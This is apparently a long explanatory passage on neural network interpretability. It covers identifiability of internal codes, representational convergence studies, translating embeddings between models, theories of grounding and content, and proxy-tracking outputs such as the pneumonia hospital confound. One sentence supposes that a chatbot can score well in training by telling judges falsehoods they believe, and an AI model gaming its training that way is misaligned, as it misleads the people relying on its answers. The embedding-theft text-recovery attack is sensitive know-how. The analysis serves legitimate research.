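The construction shuffles clusters. Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs, trucks and ships. The unembeddings of these classes are arrows pointing north, east, south and west, respectively, and the final activation for each photograph is an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction of its class. In a second network, dogs and trucks have swapped places in both the unembeddings and the final activations.

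If the unembeddings have length 3, both networks give a cat photograph a 0.907 probability of being a cat. The first gives "dog" 0.045 and "truck" 0.002, and the second swaps these two values, so the KL divergence is about 0.13. If the unembeddings have length 18, both networks are almost certain about every photograph, and the divergence drops below 0.000001. Yet no linear map converts one code into the other. A linear map that keeps north in place must also keep south in place, but truck photographs are south in the first network and east in the second.

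Nielsen and colleagues ran a numerical version with unembeddings of increasing length. They compared the codes by mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a linear map connects two codes and close to 0 if they are not linearly related.

| Length of unembeddings | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The information about the layout is in the probabilities of the wrong answers. In the four-class example with length 18, the log-ratio between "cat" and "dog" for a cat photograph is 18 in one network and 36 in the other. The KL divergence gives this difference almost no weight, because both networks assign "dog" a probability near zero. Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined another distance, which compares log-probabilities, and proved that codes are similar when this distance is small. The guarantee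 is informative only when the distance is below 1/(2M), and the real image classifiers they tested were not that close.

Those classifiers learned to sort the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs into ten classes, with a final activation of only two numbers. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one training run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. Their KL divergence was about 1.1, so they performed about equally well without producing nearly the same outputs. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes. The experiment shows that shuffled clusters do occur in training, but not how common they are in larger networks.

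Larger networks seem to learn more similar codes. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of several widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, on an artificial task with points in a plane. The wider networks had more similar codes on average, and varied less. Roeder and colleagues had also observed that codes come closer to linear equivalence as models and datasets grow.

### Linear patterns that equivalent models share

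Researchers often find linear patterns in language models. For example, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Such a pattern might be an accident of one model's internal code, or it might be one that every model with the same outputs must share. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) worked out which patterns must be shared.

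Marconato and colleagues first extended the theorem to models with different numbers of dimensions and models that fail the diversity condition. In such models, part of the final activation may have no effect on the outputs. For example, if all unembeddings have 0 as their third coordinate, then (2, 1, 7) and (2, 1, −400) give the same scores. Two models with the same outputs must still match up to an invertible linear map in the part that contributes to the scores, but the rest can differ without limit. The contributing part has the same number of dimensions in both models, and Marconato and colleagues call this number the effective complexity.

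A pattern inside the contributing part can be equivalent to a fact about the model's behaviour. The two adjective differences are parallel there exactly when the log-ratio of the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is always a fixed multiple of the log-ratio for "lucky" and "luckiest", whatever text comes before. Anyone could check this from the model's output probabilities alone. Outside the contributing part, differences that are parallel in one model need not be parallel in an equivalent model.

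Marconato and colleagues proved a similar result for questions about a text. Suppose a model reads a passage followed by "Is the text written in English?" In some models, a fixed linear formula converts the final activation for the passage alone into the one for the passage with the question, at least in the directions that affect the answer. A linear probe can then predict the model's "yes" or "no" from the activation for the passage alone. Models with the same outputs either all have this linear relationship within the contributing part or all lack it.

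Researchers also see parallel differences when they plot whole vectors, including the parts that the theorem leaves free. Any distortions in those parts must be small in practice, because large ones would hide the pattern. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the architecture, the training procedure or the choice of dimension may lead models to a few of the many possible codes. If so, trained networks could be more alike internally than their outputs require.

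### How alike trained networks are

Researchers can test this with model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained map. If the combined network works well, the map has converted the first network's code into one that the second network's layers can use. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) reports that experiments by Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015 and by Bansal and colleagues in 2021 showed that a linear map is often enough. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) adds that Lenc and Vedaldi found early layers easier to exchange than later ones. It also cites newer studies in which networks remained compatible although their internal codes did not match, so a successful stitch is weak evidence that two codes have the same structure.

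In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their codes converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's theory that visible things are shadows of ideal forms.

Huh and colleagues tested this on 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image and its caption, they found the ten images with the most similar activations in a vision model and the ten captions with the most similar activations in a language model. If three of those captions belong to three of those images, the overlap is 0.3. Unrelated codes would have an average overlap of about 0.01. The overlap between vision and language models was higher for more capable language models. The trend was weaker when they used centered kernel alignment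 (CKA), which compares the models' full tables of similarities between all pairs of items.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out two ways in which larger models can score higher by luck. CKA rises when activations have many dimensions and there are few items to compare, even if the codes are unrelated. Larger models also have more layers, and the usual practice is to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that they no longer belonged to the images, and repeating the whole search many times. They took a high value τ of these shuffled scores as the new zero:

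corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

With τ at 0.3, for example, a raw score of 0.4 becomes 0.14. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

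Koepke and colleagues tested how detailed this agreement is. Among 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. They kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries but searched for neighbours in larger collections. With ten neighbours, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 in a collection of 15 million items. The overlap stayed roughly stable when they compared the nearest 1% of items instead of a fixed ten. It also stayed stable between models trained on the same kind of data. Models trained on images and models trained on text therefore seem to form similar broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that the gains in agreement from stronger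 language models level off in recent ones.

A low CKA score does not show whether networks disagree about the large-scale structure or only about exact distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tried to separate the two. For each model they built a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all items with the least total length, and counted how many links two models had in common. This overlap still rose with model size after correction for chance. They then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well the two models' lengths, a and b, match:

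weight = e^(−|log a − log b| / τ), where this τ sets the tolerance

Lengths of 0.5 and 0.6 get a weight of 0.83 when the tolerance τ is 1, but practically zero when τ is 0.01. The scores fell and the trend flattened as τ shrank. You and colleagues concluded that models converge much more on which items are related, both nearby and across the whole collection, than on distances. However, the stricter settings are a demanding test, since they give almost no credit for lengths that differ by a fifth.

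Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies conflict because they test agreement of different strengths. A spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The tree test therefore mostly repeats a test of nearest neighbours and is weak evidence about the large-scale structure. Shi and colleagues also dispute that the correction by Gröger and colleagues rules out global convergence. The CKA trend can disappear because the correction is applied to the best match over all layers, whose chance level also depends on the model. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end, the corrected trend kept its direction.

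There is therefore a good case that networks converge on broad neighbourhoods, but a poor case that they converge on exact distances. Whether they converge on large-scale geometry is an open question. Networks with identical outputs need not share even the same neighbourhoods, because an invertible linear map can change which items are neighbours.

### Translating embeddings without matched examples

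Models trained on the same kind of data can be much closer to each other. Text embedding models turn a passage into one list of numbers, and search engines use these lists to find passages with similar meanings. Two such models usually give lists that look unrelated for the same passage, but a translation between them is easy to learn from enough passages embedded by both. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned a translation without any passages embedded by both models.

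Their method, vec2vec, starts with up to a million embeddings from each of two models, made from different texts. One small network converts the first model's embeddings into a shared code, and another does so for the second model. A shared network processes the result, and two more networks convert it back into either model's format. Training adjusts all of them to meet four demands:

- Other networks, trained to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, should fail to do so.
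- An embedding converted into the shared code and back should come out unchanged.
- An embedding translated into the other model's format and back should also come out unchanged.
- Pairs of embeddings should be as similar after translation as before.

When Jha and colleagues dropped the last two demands or the checks on the shared code, the translation failed in the one pair of models they tried this on.

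They tested the translations on new passages from the same source, the Natural Questions dataset. For each translated embedding, they checked whether the closest of 8,192 genuine embeddings belonged to the right passage. It did in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. The cosine similarity between the translation and the right embedding was between 0.74 and 0.92, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Three of the five models were built on the same base model and their embeddings already matched without translation, so the high scores between those three are unremarkable. Between models with different bases, untranslated embeddings almost never matched, but translated ones still matched in 82% to 100% of cases.

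The translations were less reliable on unfamiliar material. On medical records, accuracy between models with different bases ranged from 1% to 60%. Between ordinary text models and CLIP, which learned from images with captions, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

Dar showed that a much simpler translation works as well on the original test. The mini-vec2vec method sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and measures how similar the clusters within each model are to one another. It then pairs the clusters across the two models so that these similarities match as closely as possible. If two embeddings from different models have similar distances to all the paired clusters, their texts are probably similar. The method computes a rotation from these rough matches, then alternates between improving the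 matches and the rotation. It needs 60,000 sentences and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and its accuracy was 96% to 100%.

The final map is linear and close to a rotation, so distances and angles, as well as neighbours, are nearly the same across the models. The match is closer than the identifiability theorem suggests, but text embedding models have less freedom than the theorem allows. People compare these embeddings by angle, so stretching the space would change the models' behaviour, while rotating it would not. Dar's experiments used models of modest size and English texts from a single source, so they are weak evidence about chatbots' hidden layers and do not contradict the low overlap between images and text.

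Jha and colleagues also showed that someone who steals a database of embeddings from an unknown model can translate them into the format of a familiar model and then use existing tools to recover text. For some pairs of models, this revealed information about up to 80% of the emails in a sample of 50. The shared geometry makes the translation possible, but the thief can connect the embeddings to words only by running the familiar model on known text and seeing which embeddings it produces.

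### Facts that survive a change of code

If a statement about activations is true of one version of a network and false of another with identical outputs, it describes an arbitrary feature of the code. The table sorts some common statements by this test. The changes that leave the outputs the same are reordering and rescaling for hidden ReLU units, and invertible linear maps for final activations.

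| Fact about the network | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| The position of a hidden unit in its layer | No |
| The size of a hidden unit's activation | No |
| Which inputs make a hidden unit active | Yes |
| The ratio between a hidden unit's activations on two inputs | Yes |
| A hidden unit's activation times its outgoing weight | Yes |
| One coordinate of the final activation | No |
| Angles, distances and neighbours among final activations | No |
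| Differences between output scores | Yes |
| Whether a linear probe can predict a property from the final activation | Yes |
| Whether two differences between final activations are parallel | Yes |

By this standard, Lucie's question about the 13,483 has no answer as she put it, because the number could have been 134.83. She could still ask which applicants activate the neuron, how strongly it responds to her compared with them, and how much it adds to the totals in the next layer. Rescaling the neuron changes its activation and its outgoing weights in opposite ways, so an interpretation that accounts for both is unaffected.

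Researchers can still study angles and distances, but they need a further reason to trust them, such as finding the same arrangement in several separately trained networks. Even facts that hold for a network and all its exact equivalents may not hold for one retrained from a different random start, which may give nearly the same answers with its clusters in a different order. Tools that researchers apply to activations, such as sparse autoencoders, can introduce further differences.

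## What would make an interpretation of the numbers correct

Suppose a researcher knows every fact about SmartCredit that stays the same under a change of code. She could still ask whether a neuron that responds to late card payments represents late payments, unreliable people, or nothing at all. Philosophers call what a state represents its content. An interpretation is correct if it gives a state the content it has, so checking an interpretation requires some account of where content comes from.

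### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) starts from a thought experiment that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad published in 1990. A learner who knows no language has only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up one string of shapes leads only to other strings, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Harnad argued that programs that manipulate symbols are in the same position, because people can interpret the symbols but nothing in the program connects them to the world. The symbol grounding problem is how such symbols could have meaning without an interpreter.

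Harnad built on the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle described in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook for answering Chinese notes in Chinese. People outside may find his answers fluent, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Harnad asked the narrower question of what the symbols are about, leaving aside whether anyone understands them.

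Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neural networks face the same problem with vectors, or lists of numbers, in place of symbols. They call it the vector grounding problem. An embedding is less arbitrary than a shape in a dictionary, because words that people use in similar ways get similar embeddings, but this similarity still relates numbers only to other numbers.

### Why structure alone does not fix reference

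Perhaps a rich enough structure determines what its parts refer to. For example, four activations might be about four rooms because they are related to each other in the same way the rooms are. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman attacked a similar idea, Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. The philosopher Hilary Putnam later developed a related argument about language.

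Suppose a program has four internal states, A, B, C and D, and the only similar pairs are A and B, B and C, and C and D. A flat has a kitchen, a hall, a study and a bedroom in a row, with a door between each room and the next. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the states with the rooms. If similar states have to correspond to rooms joined by a door, only two pairings preserve the structure. They match A, B, C and D to the rooms in order, either from the kitchen to the bedroom or from the bedroom to the kitchen.

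But the interpreter chose that correspondence. Someone who prefers a scrambled pairing can let "similar" correspond to a different relation, as in the last row of the table.

| Rooms paired with A, B, C, D | Pairs of rooms that "similar" must pick out |
|---|---|
| kitchen, hall, study, bedroom | kitchen–hall, hall–study, study–bedroom |
| bedroom, study, hall, kitchen | the same three pairs |
| study, kitchen, bedroom, hall | study–kitchen, kitchen–bedroom, bedroom–hall |

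For any of the 24 pairings, replacing each state in the list of similar states with its room produces a relation between rooms that has exactly the right structure. The same method would work with four planets. Newman concluded that if we know only that some relation with a given structure holds between certain things, we know almost nothing about them except how many there are.

Putnam's version applies to whole sentences. If "kitchen" refers to the study, "hall" refers to the kitchen, and "has a door to" refers to the relation in the last row, the sentence "The kitchen has a door to the hall" is still true. If we reinterpret the names and relations together in this way, every true sentence remains true, so even a complete list of true sentences does not determine what the words refer to.

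An obvious objection is that the relation in the last row is only a list of pairs made up for the purpose. David Lewis, who also introduced the signalling game, replied to Putnam that some relations are more natural than others and that words refer to the natural ones where possible. Preferring natural relations rules out 22 pairings in the example, but not the mirror image. The translation between embedding models without matched texts also relied on such a restriction, since it used the same similarity measure for both models.

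Another reply is that a state's cause determines what it refers to. If standing in the kitchen produces state A, then A refers to the kitchen and not to the study. Putnam objected that we could reinterpret the word "causes" too. Defenders of causal theories answer that the causing itself fixes the reference, however people describe it. I see no way to do without something like this reply, since it is the only one that also excludes the mirror image.

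### Five kinds of grounding

People who say that a system needs grounding often mean different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings, which the table illustrates with the word "dog".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Images, sounds and movements stored in the same system |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
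| Communicative | The way a conversation partner uses "dog" |
| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. Even Harnad's own solution did this, by connecting symbols to sensory representations. A camera image inside a computer is another list of numbers, and something still has to make those numbers represent a dog. They allow an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their role in reasoning. The letters in the group equations of *In-Context Algebra* were similar, because they were defined only by their roles.

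*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) proposes that if language models refer to anything, they do so because people's use of words to refer has left traces in how words relate to each other, and training turns these traces into stable numerical relations. Newman's argument shows why the proposal has to include people's use of words as well as the relations.

### Causes and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw their answer from theories that philosophers developed for animals. On their account, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training selected the state for carrying that information.

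Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke. But every effect carries information about its cause, so carrying information isn't enough to make something a representation. A representation must also guide what the system does, and it must be able to be wrong. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and some optical illusions make them respond where there is no edge. We can call this a mistake only if we know what the neurons are supposed to do.

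A thing's function is what it was selected to do. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is their function. Similarly, evolution selected some neurons for detecting edges, so that is their function. When they respond and no edge is present, they fail at that function and misrepresent the scene.

Language models have only indirect causal links to most things. The people who wrote the training texts saw dogs and fires, and the texts carry information about both. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people often rely on indirect links too. Most of us can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it.

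Selection is harder to establish because in pretraining a model learns to predict the next token, which is a task about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can sometimes do this most efficiently by tracking what the text describes, because there are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its activations encoded which squares held the current player's pieces. When researchers changed an activation to indicate the other player's piece on a square, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

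The example is good evidence that predicting text can produce states that track something other than the next token. It is weaker evidence about dogs and uranium, because the list of moves completely determines the Othello board. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that pretraining can be enough in limited domains.

They are more confident about fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. Suppose human judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. Training then makes the preferred answers more likely and the others less likely. This strengthens internal states that help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. If such a state later leads to a false answer, it has failed at its function.

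The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd for such a minor procedure to determine whether a model's states have meaning, when pretraining accounts for most of what the models can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how much a system can do is a separate question from whether its states have content, since very simple animals have states with content.

A more serious difficulty is that judges can reward only what they believe to be true, so if they all believe a myth, training favours it. The history of selection therefore fits both the interpretation that the states track the facts and the interpretation that they track what the judges would accept. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* defends a view closer to the second, that these models represent a class of appropriate text defined by their makers and do not directly represent the world.

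The theory also implies that an interpreter needs a network's training record as well as its weights. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained chatbot. The two networks would give the same answers and pass the same tests, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the copy's states would have no content, because the copy has no history.

Adding a camera or a robot body does not automatically determine what a model's internal states refer to. In the SayCan robot, a language model breaks instructions into steps, but its weights do not change when the robot succeeds or fails, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states refer to. In a later summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast SayCan with newer robot models, whose training strengthens internal states that lead to successful actions.

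### What SmartCredit's "high risk" refers to

Cappelen and Dever start from a different theory, which Saul Kripke developed for human language. Somebody gives a thing a name, and others learn it from earlier speakers. What they refer to when they use the name depends on this chain of speakers, not on what they believe about the thing. A person can refer to Aristotle even if most of what she believes about him is false.

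Cappelen and Dever similarly propose that SmartCredit's outputs can be about high risk because of their causal history. The training scores came from human assessors, who already used words for risk. Kripke's theory relies on speakers who intend to use a name as others do, and a neural network may have no intentions, so Cappelen and Dever look for a more general version of the theory without the specifically human parts.

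This theory and the selection theory can disagree about the same network. Suppose the old assessors gave low scores to everyone from one district, although most people there repaid their loans, and SmartCredit learns to do the same. If its scores inherit their meaning from the assessors' word "risk", then its low scores for reliable borrowers in that district are mistakes, as the assessors' were. If training selected its states for matching the assessors, then those scores are correct because they accurately represent what an assessor would have said.

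As with SkinVision's relabelled display, the words on the screen do not determine what the output means. A system that prints "Lucie is high risk" might even be using a category that people have no word for, as Cappelen and Dever argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. They imagine a program that searches medical records, weather data and traffic records to find out why a town's people are dying younger. The program picks out some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure, and no human concept covers all three. People could use the closest concept they have, which would give them only an approximate understanding of the program, or they could introduce a new word for whatever it picks out.

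### The case against

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known objection in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would fail when asked about things it had never perceived, for example how to build a coconut catapult.

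Language models now give plausible answers to such questions, so the prediction was poor. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore consider a stronger version of the thought experiment, in which the castaways never notice the change. The octopus's messages still seem to have only the meaning the castaways read into them.

A causal chain connects the octopus's words to the world. Coconuts led the castaways to use the word "coconut", and their messages led the octopus to use it. This is a better reply than saying that the form of language reflects the world because people tend to mention events in the order they happened, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered". Such patterns give the octopus only more structure, which Newman's argument shows to be insufficient. Bender and Koller also define meaning in terms of what a speaker intends to communicate, and the causal chain doesn't give the octopus any such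 intention. But that objection concerns messages, and a researcher can study what activations carry information about without resolving it.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to the selection condition. A frog represents flies and also depends on catching them, so it goes hungry when its fly detector misfires. A language model is instead rewarded in training for text that human judges approve of, so its only contact with the world is indirect, through those judges.

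Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that this describes how the states get their content and does not show that the states have none. But the objection does expose a real difference, because a chatbot can do well in training by telling judges the false things they believe, while a frog cannot live on things that judges mistake for flies.

Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, so it stops firing if the fly disappears, but a trained language model stays the same when the world changes until somebody gives it new text. A model trained on Earth might still advise settlers on Mars to step outside for fresh air.

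The example shows that the model's information is out of date, but outdated information can still have content. A settler who had slept through the journey might give the same advice, and it would be wrong because "outside" would refer to the Martian surface. Cojocariu could answer that when the advice comes from the model, the settlers supply this reference as they read it.

These objections rest on the view that grounding is a kind of experience, which animals have before any language, and that no evaluation in language can detect it. If that is right, experiments on activations cannot settle whether a network refers to anything, though they can still show which information it uses.

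Others think the selection theory's requirements are too weak. A reader of the summary by Coelho Mollo and Millière commented that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers to behave successfully. The theory probably implies that some controllers have states with content. This is less strange than it sounds, because a system can have such states without a mind or understanding.

### A standard that researchers can test

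Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, avoids much of this dispute. She chooses a task and asks whether a network's activations represent some property of the inputs when it performs that task. Her three criteria are:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

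Researchers can test for information with a probe. Let Z be the property and h the activation. The information that h carries about Z is the amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand, and H(Z | h) is what remains once h is known. A probe's average cross-entropy error cannot be smaller than the remaining uncertainty, so the information is at least H(Z) minus that error. Suppose half the sentences in a test have a singular subject and half a plural one, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, its error is −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits, and the activations carry at least 0.85 bits. A probe with high error doesn't show that the information is missing, because a better probe might find it.

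Harding's measure is based on correlation over many inputs, so it allows for errors on individual inputs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that the philosopher Fred Dretske used a stricter definition, under which a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. A state that carries information in this sense can never be mistaken.

Information is also not enough. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the point that a system can carry a lot of information about something without having any state that represents it, because nothing in the system responds to that information as being about that thing. Harding's test for use is to remove the information and see whether the network performs worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract the information, so she considers every successful probe g that is a plausible stand-in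 for them. An intervention a counts as removing information if it makes all these probes less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Harding's example is a model filling the gap in "The man with the children … at us". It should choose "waves", because "man" is singular. Suppose an intervention removes the model's information about number. A probe that gave "singular" a probability of 0.95 might now give it 0.5, which raises the probe's uncertainty from 0.29 bits to 1 bit. If the model uses information about number, "waves" and "wave" should become about equally likely. The intervention must leave everything else alone. If it also damages information about which noun is the verb's subject, the result is weak evidence about whether the model uses number.

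To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding supposes that a model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explains the failure only if some activation can indicate "verb" when the word is a noun, and if later layers then treat the word as a verb.

Some papers leave out this third criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for its purposes, because testing for use already involves switching a represented truth value and watching what happens. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects that a general account of representation should not depend on the choice of task.

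Whether SmartCredit uses a piece of information can depend on which task it is judged by. If a researcher removed its information about applicants' districts, its scores might match the old assessors less well but predict defaults better. In that case, by Harding's test, the network uses the information to match the assessors but not to predict defaults. The experiment doesn't establish which of these is SmartCredit's real task, a part of the grounding problem that Harding deliberately sets aside.

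### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Even a well-tested representation may leave out what people most want to know, such as what the system believes or wants. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, a system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the complete statement is not enough either, because a lending system might represent that banks often refuse loans to a certain group as a belief or as a goal.

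Chalmers therefore argues for propositional interpretability, which means finding a system's attitudes to whole statements, such as beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence. The ideal would be a "thought log" that lists these attitudes as they change. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

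Chalmers uses a broad notion of attitude, which applies even to a thermostat, to avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds. A thermostat represents the current temperature and has another temperature as its goal. Chalmers also relies on information and use to determine content, but thinks neither is enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open. Unlike Harding, Chalmers treats the possibility of error as something any good theory of content must allow for, but not as something that helps determine what a particular state represents.

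Content may also depend on a system's surroundings. In a thought experiment by Putnam, another planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. A person on Earth and an exact duplicate there both say "water", but they refer to different liquids. If the same holds for AI, a researcher cannot read everything a network represents from its internal numbers alone. Chalmers suggests that interpreters include facts about the environment where they know them, and otherwise settle for a description such as "the clear liquid around here". Such a description would usually be enough to predict what the system will do, but not to decide whether the system is right.

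### Questions to ask of a claimed meaning

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a good theory of content for neural networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how errors are possible, identify which states carry the content, and help predict the effects of interventions. Similar demands apply to individual claims. If a researcher claims that a neuron in SmartCredit represents missed card payments, a judge should ask:

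- Which numbers carry the meaning? It might be this neuron alone or a pattern across several, and the claim may hold only for certain applicants.
- Does the neuron predict missed payments for new applicants? If low income predicts its activation equally well, the researcher needs applicants with low incomes and perfect payment records.
- What connects the neuron to payments apart from its relations to other neurons? Those relations might fit another interpretation just as well.
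- Does the network use the information? Removing it should change the scores, and the researcher should say which task they are better or worse for.
- What would count as a mistake? There should be possible cases in which the neuron indicates a missed payment, the applicant paid on time, and later layers lower the score anyway.
- What did training reward? If the records contained errors, the neuron may track what the records said and not what the applicants did.
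- Is the claim about a concept, a belief or a goal? A neuron that is active when payments are late does not show that the network believes Lucie will pay late again.
- Does "missed card payments" fit exactly, or is it only the closest phrase people have? The cases in which the neuron and the phrase disagree are the ones to examine.

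## Reading the output scores

Designers give an output a label such as "pneumonia" or "credit score" to name what they want it to track. After training, the output may instead track a proxy, a property that tended to accompany the intended one in the training data. To check, a researcher asks what the training signal rewarded and which proxies the network could have tracked for the same reward. The researcher then finds inputs for which the intended property and a proxy would give different scores, and measures which one the output follows.

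SmartCredit's training, as Cappelen and Dever describe it, rewarded agreement with human assessors. If it used squared error, the best output for a file is the average of the scores that assessors gave to similar files. For example, if two past applicants had identical files and one assessor gave 500 while another gave 600, an output of 550 has the smallest total squared error, 50² + 50² = 5,000. It is therefore safest to read Lucie's 550 as an estimate of the average assessor's opinion. To find out whether it also tracks repayment, the bank would need records of people who repaid their loans despite poor ratings from assessors. It probably has few, because banks seldom lend to people with poor ratings.

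### A pneumonia score that partly followed the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

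On new images from the two hospitals together, the AUC was 0.931. On images from a group of hospitals in Indiana, which weren't used in training, it was only 0.815. The AUC was also lower on each training hospital separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Networks trained on just one of these hospitals scored about the same on that hospital's images (0.802 and 0.750). Pooling the images therefore barely helped the network detect pneumonia within either hospital, and the high combined AUC came from comparing images from one hospital with images from the other.

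Such comparisons were easy because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had the label "pneumonia", but only 1.2% of the NIH images did. Suppose one hospital has 34 cases among 100 images and another has 1 among 100. Every image from the first hospital gets the same high score, and every image from the second gets the same low score. There are 35 × 165 = 5,775 pairs of a sick and a healthy patient. The sick patient has the higher score in 34 × 99 = 3,366 pairs and the lower score in 66, and the other 2,343 are ties. With ties counted as half, the AUC is 0.79. On the real test images, ranking by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

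Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of an image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital.

This shows that the hospital can be identified from the images, but not that the pneumonia network used that information. To test that, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and the sets differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

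| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an image came from did not help predict the disease, the network did equally well on images from its training hospitals and from Indiana. The more the hospital helped predict the disease, the better the network did on images from its training hospitals, but this gain did not carry over to Indiana. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the differences within the Indiana column are uncertain. The gap between the two columns was statistically significant in all four unequal sets.

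The label was also a proxy for pneumonia. The Mount Sinai labels came from software that processed radiologists' reports and marked an image as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Training therefore rewarded the network for predicting what the radiologist would report, which may differ from what the patient had.

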